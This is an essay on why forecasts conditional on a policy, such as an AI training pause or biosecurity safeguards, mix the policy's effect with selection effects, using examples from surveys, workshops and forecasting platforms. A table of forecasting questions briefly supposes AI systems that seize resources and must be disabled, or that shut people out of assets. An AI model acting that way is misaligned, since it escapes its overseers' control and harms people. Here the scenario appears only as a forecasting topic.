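# Estimating the effects of AI governance decisions from conditional forecasts

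## What a conditional forecast says and what a decision-maker needs to know

A conditional forecast is a probability for one event if another happens, such as the chance of a recession if the central bank raises interest rates, or of a serious AI accident if a government adopts some rule. Expert surveys, forecasting platforms, betting markets and AI systems all produce these forecasts. People who work on AI governance (the laws, standards and company rules for building and using AI) would like to use them to choose between policies. To do so, they need to know how much a decision would change the chance of the outcome, which a conditional forecast does not in general provide.

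*Introducing Decision Forecasts*, a September 2026 post from FutureSearch, a company that sells AI-generated forecasts, gives a clear example. The post's writer played a senior policymaker deciding whether to back a pause on AI development, and asked Claude Opus 5, a language model from Anthropic, how likely it was that an event primarily caused by AI would do more than $1 billion in damage. Opus 5 put the probability at about 62% if the US legislates a pause on frontier training (the training of the most capable AI models) before the end of 2026, and about 8% if it does not. According to the post, most people would take this to mean that a pause makes a billion-dollar AI catastrophe roughly eight times more likely.

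Opus 5's written reasoning was different. It gave the pause a 1.5% chance of passing, and argued that a Republican Congress and an executive keen on fast AI development would enact one within weeks only after a severe shock to the political system. "It's overwhelmingly a world reached through a shock," it wrote. The shock would cause both the law and the damage. So the 62% describes the conditions under which Congress would pass a pause, and gives very little information about the pause's effects. FutureSearch's writer thought the forecast well reasoned and blamed the question, which seems fair. The example is useful because the forecaster wrote down the reason for the gap, but it is one query to one model, from a company that sells a remedy, so it doesn't show how often such gaps arise.

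Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill to impose such a pause in September 2026, as reported in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version would halt work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had its safety rules in place. Neither chamber's version had become law. The November elections then gave Democrats majorities in the incoming Congress, though Crowell & Moring expects divided government to leave the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). The new Congress sits only after the deadline in FutureSearch's question, so a pause in 2027 would be a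 different condition, and a smaller shock could explain it.

### Conditional pairs and annulled questions

Let A be the adoption of the policy and Y the outcome. P(Y | A) is the probability of Y given that the policy is adopted, and P(Y | not A) is the probability of Y given that it is not. Together they form a conditional pair. In the example, the pair is 62% and 8%, a gap of 54 percentage points.

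The forecasting platform Metaculus made conditional pairs a standard question type in February 2023, calling the condition the "parent" question and the outcome the "child". In an example from the launch post, Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023), forecasters put the chance that Alphabet's market value would fall below $1 trillion at 56% if Microsoft's search engine, Bing, reached a 5% market share, and at 44% if it did not. The post suggested that a good pair might be one where the parent causes the child or one where a single factor drives both, so the parent has never had to be a cause of the child.

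Only one condition in a pair of conditional questions can be met. When the parent question resolves, Metaculus annuls the conditional question whose condition failed, and nobody receives a score for it. Betting markets refund the bets instead. In *Prediction market does not imply causation*, Dynomight (2022) imagines a bet on whether carbon emissions will rise if a climate treaty becomes law; if the treaty fails, both sides get their money back. In the pause example, Opus 5 estimates a 98.5% chance that no law passes, in which case the 62% forecast will never be checked against an outcome.

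A missing P(Y | not A) can sometimes be calculated from other forecasts. Dynomight, a pseudonymous blogger, does this for a 2022 market on whether a nuclear weapon would be launched in combat that year, conditional on NATO declaring a no-fly zone in Ukraine. That market stood at 18%, while separate markets gave 6% for a launch and 5% for a declaration. The probability of both a launch and a declaration was 0.05 × 0.18 = 0.009, which leaves 0.06 − 0.009 = 0.051 for a launch without a declaration. Dividing by the 0.95 chance of no declaration gives P(Y | not A) ≈ 5.4%, so a launch was about 3.3 times as likely with a no-fly zone as without one.

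These figures determine the probability of every combination of the two events, but they don't show why the events are correlated. Declaring a no-fly zone could lead to clashes between NATO and Russian aircraft, and so to escalation. Or the declaration could have no effect itself and merely reveal that NATO's leaders are aggressive and likely to take other dangerous steps. Dynomight finds the first explanation more plausible, as most people would, but that judgement comes from knowledge about war, not from the prices.

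Conditional questions have one advantage over plain ones when people act on forecasts, because acting on a plain forecast can make it wrong. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a stylised example from the Covid-19 pandemic. Officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many infections exceeds one half, and many infections occur if and only if there is no distancing. Every plain forecast then fails, because a forecast above one half leads to few infections and any other forecast leads to many. A conditional forecast that many infections are certain without distancing and impossible with it stays correct after officials have read it. Conditioning on the decision is sure to solve the problem if the forecast influences the outcome only through the decision and nothing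 else affects both the decision and the outcome. A pause that follows a shock violates the second condition.

### Observing a policy and imposing it

The quantity a decision-maker wants has its own notation. P(Y | do(A)), the interventional probability, is the probability of Y if a decision put A in place, with the causes that normally lead to A left as they are. The effect of the policy is

P(Y | do(A)) − P(Y | do(not A)),

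in percentage points, or the ratio of the same two numbers.

Epidemiologists and economists often express this using potential outcomes. The textbook *Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2024) introduces them with a patient named Zeus, who receives a heart transplant and dies five days later. Zeus has two potential outcomes, one with the transplant and one without it. If they differ, the transplant had an effect on him. For a policy, let Y₁ be the outcome with the policy and Y₀ the outcome without it, each equal to 1 if the disaster occurs and 0 if it does not. Then P(Y | do(A)) is the probability that Y₁ = 1, and P(Y | do(not A)) is the probability that Y₀ = 1.

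If the pause passes, we observe Y₁ and never learn Y₀. Hernán and Robins handle this as is usual in their field, by estimating an average effect over many patients instead of the effect for one. A national pause on AI training has no such population, because the only case is the United States in 2026. The probabilities in the definition of the effect therefore have to express a forecaster's uncertainty about that single case.

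The two kinds of probability cover different sets of worlds. P(Y | A) is the probability that Y₁ = 1 in the worlds where the policy comes about. P(Y | do(A)) is the probability that Y₁ = 1 across all the worlds that are possible before the decision, including the many calm ones where Congress would never have acted. P(Y | not A) is the probability that Y₀ = 1 in the worlds where the policy fails. A conditional pair therefore compares Y₁ in one set of worlds with Y₀ in another. Even if the pause had no effect, so that Y₁ and Y₀ were always equal, there would still be a gap between the two conditional probabilities if the worlds with a pause were more dangerous to begin with. The part of the gap that comes from this prior difference in danger is the selection term, and on Opus 5's reasoning it makes up most of the 54 points.

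The same problem arises in medicine when a treatment goes to the sickest patients. Hernán and Robins describe a transplant that lowers the risk of death but is given mainly to patients with severe heart disease. The death rate among recipients is 1.1 times the rate among non-recipients, because the transplant's benefit lowers the ratio but the recipients' more severe disease raises it by more.

A decision-maker's own reasons for acting can also cause selection. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a donor's gift is evidence that a project will succeed, since the donor would not have funded it expecting failure. A forecaster who hears of the gift should therefore raise the probability of success even if the money makes no difference. The donor already knows what prompted the gift and wants to exclude that part of the increase.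 FutureSearch's software has separate functions for the forecaster's question and the donor's. Its guide, *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, reserves conditional forecasts for the case where "the world turns out this way" and sends users elsewhere if they control the condition.

### Four assumptions

An identifying assumption is a claim about the world that must be true for us to interpret a difference between forecasts as an effect. Four of these assumptions matter here, and each has a counterpart in Hernán and Robins.

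1. There is no unaccounted common cause, that is, nothing left out of the forecast that changes both the chance of the policy and the chance of the outcome. A cyberattack by an AI system breaks this assumption if it frightens Congress into a pause and is also the first of several costly attacks.
2. There is a real chance of either decision in every background situation that counts. If Congress would pass a pause only after a catastrophe, no forecast conditional on a pause contains information about pausing in quiet times.
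3. The policy has one well-defined version. A halt on all training above 10²⁵ operations and a six-month halt at three companies could both pass for "a pause", with different effects.
4. There is no interference, meaning that one jurisdiction's or company's policy does not change outcomes in another. A US pause that moved training runs abroad would violate this, and its effect would then depend on what other governments did.

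Hernán and Robins call conditions of this kind "often heroic" when researchers apply them to non-experimental data. *Causal assumptions*, a chapter of lecture notes from Oxford's statistics department, distinguishes two forms of the requirement of a real chance. The weak form requires the probability of treatment to be strictly between 0 and 1, while the strict form requires it to be at least some fixed distance from both. The strict form is often necessary for estimates with tolerable error. A pause with a 1.5% probability meets the weak form overall but would fail the strict form if the fixed distance were, say, 5 percentage points.

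A forecaster's beliefs about cause and effect can also be wrong. Dynomight raises the possibility that a conditional market needs only bettors who *think* the causal structure is sound, but warns against relying on it. If a forecaster believes that nothing drives both the pause and the damage, and that the other assumptions hold, the difference between the two forecasts equals the effect the forecaster expects. Inferring that the pause would really have that effect also requires the forecaster to be right. Opus 5 names a common cause in its own account, so the difference between its forecasts can't be read even as the effect it expects.

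FutureSearch's example has a further mismatch. The imagined policymaker is choosing whether to *back* a pause, but the question is about what follows if a pause becomes law. One legislator's support may change the chance of enactment by a fraction of a percentage point, so even with a perfect estimate of P(Y | do(A)), the policymaker would also need to estimate how much backing the bill helps it pass before deciding whether to back it.

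### What a scoring rule rewards

Platforms grade forecasts with a scoring rule, a formula that turns a probability and an outcome into a number. A rule is proper if forecasters get their best average score by reporting what they believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* shows that the obvious rule, a score equal to the probability given to whatever happened, is not proper. When forecasting a six on a fair die, a forecaster who reports 5% averages 0.80, while one who reports the true 17% averages only 0.72. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened, so 0 is perfect and every other score is negative. On the same die, reporting 17% averages −0.45, against −0.54 for 5% and −0.51 for 30%. The log score also penalizes false certainty. If the event doesn't happen, a forecast of 99% scores −4.6 and one of 99.9% scores −6.9.

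A proper score on a conditional question rewards forecasters for honestly reporting P(Y | A). Reporting P(Y | do(A)) instead lowers their expected score whenever the two differ. Suppose a forecaster agrees with Opus 5 that damage has a 62% chance in worlds with a pause, but also thinks that a pause adopted in ordinary times would leave the risk at 6% (an invented figure). If the pause passes, the forecaster expects to average −0.66 by reporting 62% and −1.77 by reporting 6%. The better a platform's incentives, the more reliably its forecasters will include the shock in their estimates. A good track record on conditional questions is therefore evidence of skill at estimating P(Y | A), but not necessarily at estimating effects.

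Conditional forecasts can also be scored only when their conditions occur. Boeken and colleagues call a conditional forecast observationally correct if it is right for every condition with a positive probability, and counterfactually correct if it is right for conditions with zero probability. If a policy is certain not to be adopted, a forecaster could predict anything about its effects without hurting their score. At a 1.5% probability of the pause, the forecaster has only a weak incentive to be careful about its effects.

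### Why AI governance turns to forecasts

The usual way to learn the effect of a policy is to compare places or periods that had it with others that did not, ideally after assigning it at random. The United States has never legislated a pause on frontier training, so there is no American data on one, and no government is likely to assign one at random. Hernán and Robins observe of their transplant trial that even a feasible study would take several years, and that "decisions must be made in the interim". Congress will likewise vote before anyone has outcome data for the measures in front of it. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* describes legislators who want guardrails on AI next year and worry that the technology moves faster than they can legislate, and a president who resists anything that might slow the industry.

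Metaculus says that forecasting is most valuable for complex problems that have many variables and too little data for explicit models to be easy to use. AI policy fits that description. A forecaster can draw on partial analogies, the views of engineers and legislators, and events of the past month, and can give a numerical estimate in time for a vote. Researchers have therefore begun to ask experts and experienced forecasters to estimate the risk from AI with and without a given policy.

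## Surveys and workshops that ask for risk with and without a policy

The exercise closest to a live policy choice is about biological weapons. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters (generalists with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments) to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Respondents then revised their estimates under various assumptions about what large language models could do and how companies and governments had responded.

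The experts came from leading molecular biology laboratories, a research consortium on engineering biology, workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think tanks, according to *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a Forecasting Research Institute post that accompanied the study. Of the 46 experts, 27 claimed expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. People who attend workshops on AI and biosecurity probably take the risk more seriously than the average biologist. But the superforecasters had no such link to the subject, and their forecasts rose by amounts similar to the experts' when they assumed more capable models.

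The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year. The median rose to 1.25% when the experts assumed that AI had enabled half of non-experts to synthesise living influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4% when they also assumed that AI companies protected their models against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) and that the law required companies selling made-to-order synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders.

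The gap between 1.25% and 0.4% is 0.85 percentage points, about nine-tenths of the amount by which the new capability had raised the forecasts. If the safeguards caused this whole gap, they would prevent at least 850 expected deaths a year, since each such epidemic kills more than 100,000 people, and the case for both measures would be strong. Whether they caused it depends on what the respondents imagined when they assumed the safeguards.

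### Imposed or observed

The institute's post describes experts forecasting "depending on mitigation measures being in place". The study's abstract gives the 0.4% estimate as "conditional on the adoption of LLM safeguards and mandatory nucleic acid screening". Neither wording makes clear whether respondents should treat the safeguards as imposed or as observed.

Even a respondent with fixed beliefs can give very different answers depending on whether they imagine someone imposing safeguards or imagine observing that safeguards are in place. Suppose (the figures in this example are invented) that once AI has the assumed capability, there is an 80% chance of a quiet world, where the risk without safeguards is 0.75%, and a 20% chance of an alarmed world, where police have already foiled an attack and the risk is 3.25%. The average is 1.25%, as in the survey. Suppose also that safeguards cut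 the risk by four-fifths in either world, to 0.15% and 0.65%. A respondent who imagines someone imposing them keeps the 80% and 20% chances and answers 0.25%. But if governments and companies are four times as likely to adopt safeguards in an alarmed world, then half of the worlds with safeguards are alarmed ones. A respondent who imagines observing the safeguards therefore answers 0.4%, which matches the survey's figure but would understate how much the safeguards reduce the risk.

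The selection term could also have the opposite sign. A government organised enough to pass a screening law may also be good at detecting and containing outbreaks. Epidemics would then kill fewer people in worlds with safeguards for reasons unrelated to screening, and the 0.4% figure would make the safeguards look more effective than they are.

Still, this design is much better than the question about a pause. A frightening advance in AI is the most obvious thing that could both raise the risk and prompt the safeguards, but the respondents assumed the advance in both forecasts, so it can't explain the gap between them. Other differences among worlds with that capability, such as a foiled attack or a competent government, could still contribute to the gap.

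However, fixing the capability creates a difficulty. The scenario assumes that half of non-experts can do something with AI's help, but protection against jailbreaks works by stopping them from doing it. Taken literally, the scenario is one in which the models' safeguards are in place and have failed, so only the screening of orders could reduce the risk. A more natural reading is that the models would have this effect without safeguards. Respondents who took the scenario literally would credit the safeguards with a smaller reduction in risk.

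The 1.25% forecast may also include some chance of safeguards, because the institute reports it as conditional only on the capability. If a respondent gives safeguards a 30% chance, the calculation that Dynomight used for the no-fly zone puts the risk without them at (1.25 − 0.3 × 0.4) / 0.7 ≈ 1.6%. The gap between the risks with and without safeguards is then 1.2 points rather than 0.85.

### Which safeguards, and whose median

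The 0.4% figure applies to a package of policies that the institute describes in two ways. In its list of key findings, the part that concerns AI companies is protection against jailbreaks. Later in the same post, the package also requires frontier models to be proprietary, which would stop developers from publishing the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A ban on open weights is far more contentious than protection against jailbreaks, so a legislator using the figure would need to know which version the experts had in mind.

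Legislators may well face only one part of the package. *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, announced an open letter calling for a legal duty to screen orders of synthetic DNA. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed it, as did leaders of American companies that make the DNA. Legislators deciding whether to create that duty need an estimate of the effect of screening alone. However, a law passed because of such a letter would be much closer to an imposed safeguard than one passed after an attack, so the circumstances of adoption might distort the forecast less.

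The difference between two medians also need not equal the median difference. For example, three experts might put the risk without safeguards at 0.5%, 1.25% and 5%, and the risk with them at 0.4%, 1.2% and 0.1% respectively. The medians are 1.25% and 0.4%, as in the survey, with a gap of 0.85 points. But the experts' individual reductions are 0.1, 0.05 and 4.9 points, so the median reduction is only 0.1 points. The real respondents may not have disagreed in this way. Estimating how much a typical expert expects safeguards to reduce the risk requires calculating each person's difference first and then taking the median.

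Experts disagree widely about the level of this risk. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports on a later survey by the same institute, which asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists for the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of respondents gave 0.005% or less and a quarter gave 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. When opinions differ this much, a panel's median depends heavily on whom the organisers recruit.

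### When the condition is a test score

Parry and colleagues' survey contains no policy condition, but it helps in interpreting the earlier study's other conditional forecasts. The best known used the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of problems about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The median expert in that 2025 study put the annual risk of an epidemic at 1.5%, five times the baseline, if AI matched a top team of virologists on the test. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, years before most respondents expected. In July, TIME ran the story under the headline "Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict", which presents a conditional forecast as a causal claim.

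A test score indicates what a model can do but doesn't itself cause epidemics, and respondents who thought the score was years away may have pictured a model that was also much more capable in other ways. If they had meant that any model with such a score brings the risk to 1.5%, forecasts made after April 2025 should have been near 1.5%. Parry and colleagues ran their survey after August 2025, with an outcome that was if anything easier to satisfy, and found a median of 0.3%. The median fell to 0.2% after respondents learned that language models had given novices no significant help in a laboratory trial. The comparison is rough because the two surveys used different panels. The institute told TIME that it planned to question the original experts again, which would be a better test.

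The panels' forecasts agreed more closely when the condition was nearer to the mechanism of harm. When Parry and colleagues' respondents assumed that half of the participants in a future trial succeeded at its core laboratory tasks, their median forecast was 1.3%, very close to the earlier panel's 1.25% for a world where half of non-experts can synthesise influenza. The agreement may be luck, but it makes sense that people would have steadier views about the danger from novices who can do the work than about that from a model with a high score.

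Another way to study the mechanism is to model it. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, estimates the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker. The probability rises from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI adds 10 percentage points to the share of science and engineering graduates who can synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. The report equates this increase to 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Six subject experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the report arrived at similar medians, with high uncertainty. The inputs to such a model are still guesses, but an analyst can change only the step that a safeguard acts on, and so compute something much closer to P(Y | do(A)) than a survey respondent's overall impression.

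### The AI Pathways workshop

Two years before the biorisk study, a smaller group tried to rank AI policies in a similar way. Aldred (2023), in *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop*, describes two days of forecasting by about 20 AI specialists, policy specialists and professional forecasters from Metaculus. FLI is the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that published that year's open letter calling for a six-month pause on leading AI development. The organisers wrote four scenarios for 2030, asked the specialists what would push the world towards each one, and wrote forecasting questions about the most important drivers and the policies that might affect them. On average, five or six people answered each question. Aldred advises readers to treat the medians as having "low to moderate resilience".

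That spring, programs such as Auto-GPT and BabyAGI had begun to let a language model prompt itself repeatedly in pursuit of a goal. The participants worried mainly about these programs, and considered whether one might improve its own code, a simple kind of recursive self-improvement. One policy against this would stop language models from calling their own APIs, the interfaces through which software sends requests to a model. Another, which they called export controls, would make it illegal for anyone in the United States to open-source a language model above some level of power.

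They gave self-improvement a 90% chance without API restrictions and 67% with them. The chance was 60% with both policies and 90% with one or neither. Aldred concludes that raising the chance of API restrictions could be a high-impact intervention for anyone worried about self-improving programs, and that export controls may help too.

The participants' other forecasts complicate that conclusion. They gave API restrictions a 7% chance of adoption by 2027, and the two policies together a 5% chance. So in five of every seven worlds with API restrictions, export controls are there as well, and the 67% is largely a forecast about both policies at once. If the risk is 60% in those five worlds and 67% on average over all seven, it must be

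(7 × 67% − 5 × 60%) / 2 = 84.5%

in the two worlds that have API restrictions alone. On these numbers, restricting APIs without export controls lowers the chance of self-improvement by about 5 points, not 23, and most of the benefit appears only when the second policy joins the first. The result is sensitive to rounding: with a joint probability of 4% instead of 5%, the answer would be 76%. And medians from half a dozen people, who may not have been the same people for each question, don't have to obey the laws of probability. But it shows how easily a reader can credit one policy with the work of two.

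The direction of the selection bias is also unclear. If an alarming incident with self-prompting programs leads to the restrictions, as a shock would lead to the pause, the true effect is larger than the gap. If the restrictions come from strong general support for regulation, which also slows AI down in other ways, the gap exaggerates the effect. The participants had considered the alarming case, because they also made forecasts conditional on an AI catastrophe and judged limits on training compute (the amount of computation used to train a model) more likely after one. Aldred mentions no attempt to remove the influence of such events from the forecasts conditional on a policy.

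One result from the workshop is still useful because the participants explained it. They estimated a 68% chance of more than ten developers at the frontier in 2030 with compute restrictions, and a 51% chance without them. They reasoned that under the restrictions, the leading companies could no longer pull ahead by using more computation. Readers can check this explanation against what is known about the industry and weigh it against the slower progress the group expected from the same policy, which they couldn't do with the 17-point difference alone.

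Several of the dated forecasts have come due. The participants gave a 15% chance that the United States would require companies to report large training runs by 2026. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 did so, less than six months after Aldred's post, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. They gave a 45% chance that there would be an open-source equivalent of GPT-4 by 2027, and developers had released models of that standard by 2024. They gave a 40% chance that both major candidates would meaningfully discuss AI in the 2024 presidential debate, but it got no more than a passing mention. Forecasts that various public figures would take "a stance against AI racing" by 2025 (8.5% for the American president, about 25% for Sam Altman of OpenAI) have also come due, but Aldred doesn't define what would count as a stance.

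None of these outcomes shows how well the workshop estimated the effects of policies. The executive order is slight evidence on the question of a shock, since a reporting rule that the group thought unlikely was adopted without a catastrophe first. The 67% and 60% forecasts cannot be tested if the 2027 date passes without the restrictions.

### Conditional trees and the value of information

The workshop's organisers chose their questions by discussion. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute wanted a more systematic way to find out which future events matter most to a forecast, so they interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each interviewee estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as world population falling below 5,000, and then named intermediate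 events that would change that estimate a lot. A conditional tree is a diagram of these events, with each branch marked by how much more or less likely the final outcome becomes if the event happens.

The team wrote 75 forecasting questions from the interviews. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how their forecast of extinction would change if it did or did not occur. From these answers McCaslin and colleagues calculated the "value of information" of each question, meaning how much the forecaster expects to change their mind on learning the answer. They note that there are several mathematical versions of the idea. A standard one uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures the distance from an old probability p to a new one q:

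KL(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

This is the average improvement in log score from reporting q instead of p when q is right. For an event C and an outcome Y, the value of information is the divergence one expects before learning whether C happens:

P(C) × KL(P(Y | C), P(Y)) + P(not C) × KL(P(Y | not C), P(Y)).

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of extinction at 1%, gives a certain warning sign a 10% chance of appearing, and would raise the extinction estimate to 4% if it did. To be consistent, the forecaster must lower the estimate to (1% − 0.1 × 4%) / 0.9 ≈ 0.67% if the sign doesn't appear. The divergence is 0.0259 if the sign appears and 0.0006 if it doesn't, so the value of information is 0.1 × 0.0259 + 0.9 × 0.0006 ≈ 0.0032.

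That number means little by itself, so McCaslin and colleagues divide it by the largest value any question could have, which is the value of learning for certain whether Y will happen. For a 1% forecast, the maximum is 0.056, and the warning sign's value is about 5.6% of that. They interpret this percentage as the share of the uncertainty about Y that the question is expected to resolve.

The researchers compared some of the questions from their interviews with the AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two public platforms. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the interview questions were nine times as informative on average (p = .025). Among those that resolve later, the ratio was eleven, but it was not statistically significant.

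| Event | Origin of the question | Percentage of maximum |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI systems shut many people out of assets, voting, movement or housing | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning | Interviews | 1.68% |
| Developers have to disable a power-seeking AI | Interviews | 1.59% |
| Extinction-level pathogens become feasible | Interviews | 1.37% |
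| Success at aligning superhuman AI | Platforms | 0.28% |
| AI passes a long-standing Turing test bet | Platforms | 0.27% |
| Brain emulation | Platforms | 0.23% |
| AI reaches parity with human intelligence | Platforms | 0.14% |
| Compute restrictions | Platforms | 0.13% |

The sample was only eight forecasters, who were relatively sceptical of AI risk as a group and made many of their judgements in a minute or less. The ranking shows what would change these eight people's minds. The method looks promising for choosing what to monitor. It makes sense that the top-ranked events are concrete harms, since a sceptic about AI risk would want to see harm before expecting more of it.

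The only policy in the table is at the bottom, but this doesn't show that restricting compute does little for safety. McCaslin and colleagues write in a footnote that they did not limit their trees to causal links or "probe expert models for causality in the interviews". The measure also depends on how likely the event is. If the warning sign in the example had a 0.1% chance of appearing instead of 10%, with the same jump to 4%, its score would fall from 5.6% of the maximum to about 0.05%. That is sensible for a researcher deciding what to watch, but a policy's prior chance of adoption is irrelevant to an official who can adopt it. The interviews also favored more likely events, because the researchers asked for events with at least a 10% chance, in some cases after an earlier event in the tree. A pause with a 1.5% chance would not have qualified unless it came after something like a disaster.

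Two cases show how far apart information and effect can be:

- Developers have to spend over $5 million disabling an AI that has started to seize resources. This is the fourth event in the table and a bad sign, but a ban on disabling such systems would make matters worse.
- A law would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.5% in any world, and has a 0.1% chance of passing. It is very effective, and its value of information is about 0.003% of the maximum.

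A law that reduces risk can score zero even if it has a good chance of passing. Suppose legislators adopt the law only in worlds where the risk would otherwise be 2%, the law halves that risk, and the risk in all other worlds is 1%. The forecast is then 1% both if the law passes and if it doesn't. News that the law had passed would not change the forecast, even though repealing the law would double the risk.

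## Why the adoption of a policy carries news about the world

Every pair of forecasts, one conditional on a policy being adopted and the other on it not being adopted, mixes the policy's effect with the existing difference in danger between the worlds that adopt it and the worlds that don't, but a line of algebra can separate the two.

### Splitting the gap

In terms of potential outcomes, a conditional pair compares P(Y₁ = 1 | A) with P(Y₀ = 1 | not A). The course notes *Difference in means* split the difference between two such groups by adding and subtracting a single quantity. Here that quantity is P(Y₀ = 1 | A), the chance of disaster *without* the policy in the very worlds where Congress adopts it. The gap is then the sum of two parts:

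- effect where adopted = P(Y₁ = 1 | A) − P(Y₀ = 1 | A)
- selection term = P(Y₀ = 1 | A) − P(Y₀ = 1 | not A)

This is exact and needs no assumption about what causes what, but it does need P(Y₀ = 1 | A), which isn't in the pair and which no event will ever resolve.

We can test whether a gap can be trusted as an effect by supposing that the policy does nothing and checking whether the gap is zero. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a post on the forum LessWrong, does this for an imaginary American election in which voters fear a North Korean nuclear attack. An attack occurs in two of seven equally likely scenarios, whoever wins, so the interventional probability is 2/7 for both candidates. But whether Kim Jong-un stays in power affects both the election and the chance of an attack. One candidate wins in three scenarios and the other in four, and each group includes one attack, so the conditional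 probabilities are 1/3 and 1/4. The gap of 8 percentage points comes entirely from selection, even though everyone in the story knows that the election has no effect on the attack.

A commenter objected that the gap disappears if Kim's fate is settled before the election, because the chance of an attack is then one half if he is still in power and zero if he isn't, whoever wins. The post's writer replied that the problem arises when people forecast *before* the event that will influence both the decision and the outcome. The selection term comes from information that will affect the decision but that the forecaster lacks, either because the event hasn't happened yet or because only the decision-maker knows about it.

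### A model of the pause

A very simple model can produce the two conditional forecasts that FutureSearch obtained for a pause on frontier training, 62% with the pause and 8% without it. The inputs below are all invented, chosen to match those forecasts and the 1.5% chance that Opus 5 gave to a pause. A "shock" is an event frightening enough to overturn the politics of AI.

| | Shock | No shock |
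|---|---|---|
| Probability | 3% | 97% |
| Chance of a pause | 45% | 0.155% |
| Risk of $1 billion in damage with a pause | 68% | 5% |
| Risk of $1 billion in damage without a pause | 85% | 6.7% |

In this model the pause reduces the risk in both kinds of world. The chance of a pause is 0.03 × 45% + 0.97 × 0.155% ≈ 1.5%, and nine-tenths of that comes from worlds with a shock. The forecast conditional on a pause is therefore

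0.9 × 68% + 0.1 × 5% ≈ 62%.

Among the worlds without a pause, only 1.7% have had a shock, so the other forecast is

0.017 × 85% + 0.983 × 6.7% ≈ 8%.

The missing quantity is the risk that the worlds with a pause would have faced without one:

0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 6.7% ≈ 77%.

The effect where adopted is 62 − 77 = −15 points, and the selection term is 77 − 8 = +69 points, which add up to the gap of +54. The pause prevents a good deal of damage, but comparing 62% with 8% makes it seem to raise the risk almost eightfold.

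So Opus 5's pair is compatible with a helpful pause, but it doesn't show that a pause would help. The pair would also be 62% and 8% if a pause had no effect and the risk were 68% after a shock and 7% otherwise. It would be the same again if a pause did nothing in calm times and raised the risk after a shock from 55% to 68%. The pair can't be used to tell which of these three models is right, and Opus 5's written reasoning covers why a pause would follow a shock but not what the pause would do next.

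### Which effect a policymaker needs

Removing the selection term leaves −15 points, which is an average over worlds where a shock occurs 90% of the time. The interventional effect instead averages over all the worlds that are possible before the decision, and only 3% of those have a shock. The risk would be 0.03 × 68% + 0.97 × 5% ≈ 6.9% if a decision imposed the pause in all these worlds, and 0.03 × 85% + 0.97 × 6.7% ≈ 9.0% if a decision ruled it out in all of them. The interventional effect is therefore only about −2 points.

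The two effects differ because the pause removes 17 points of risk after a shock and 1.7 points otherwise. In relative terms it works slightly better in calm times, when it cuts the risk by a quarter rather than a fifth. But there is much less danger to remove in calm times, and Congress rarely adopts a pause then. To get from the gap to the average effect, an analyst has to take out the selection term *and* a further −13 points, the difference between what the pause does where Congress adopts it and what it does on average:

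+54 = −2 + 69 − 13.

A policymaker who must decide today, without knowing whether a shock is coming, needs the −2. Using −15 instead would overstate the benefit about sevenfold, which could easily make a pause look worthwhile when it isn't. The −15 is useful to an official drafting a bill to keep ready for a crisis, who wants to know what it would do in the circumstances where Congress is likely to pass it. It is also useful to a historian asking whether the pauses that governments actually impose do any good.

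Policymakers who can tell which kind of world they are in should use the figure for that world instead of either average. That figure is −17 after a shock and −1.7 if they are confident that no shock is coming.

### Shocks, and the direction of the distortion

We can often guess the sign of a selection term without knowing its size. *Causal Diagrams*, an epidemiology tutorial, explains how to give a sign to each arrow from a cause to its effect. An arrow is positive if more of the cause never leads to less of the effect, whatever the other causes are, and negative if more of the cause never leads to more of the effect. Multiplying the signs along a path gives the sign of the path. A shock raises the chance of both a pause and damage, so the path connecting the pause to the damage through the shock is positive. The pair of conditional forecasts then makes the pause look more harmful, or less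 helpful, than it is.

Participants in the AI Pathways workshop that Aldred describes gave the United States a 30% chance of restricting training compute by 2025 if a "moderate AI catastrophe" happened first, and 10% otherwise. They repeatedly argued that a warning shot could rally support for policies that were outside the range of acceptable opinion at the time.

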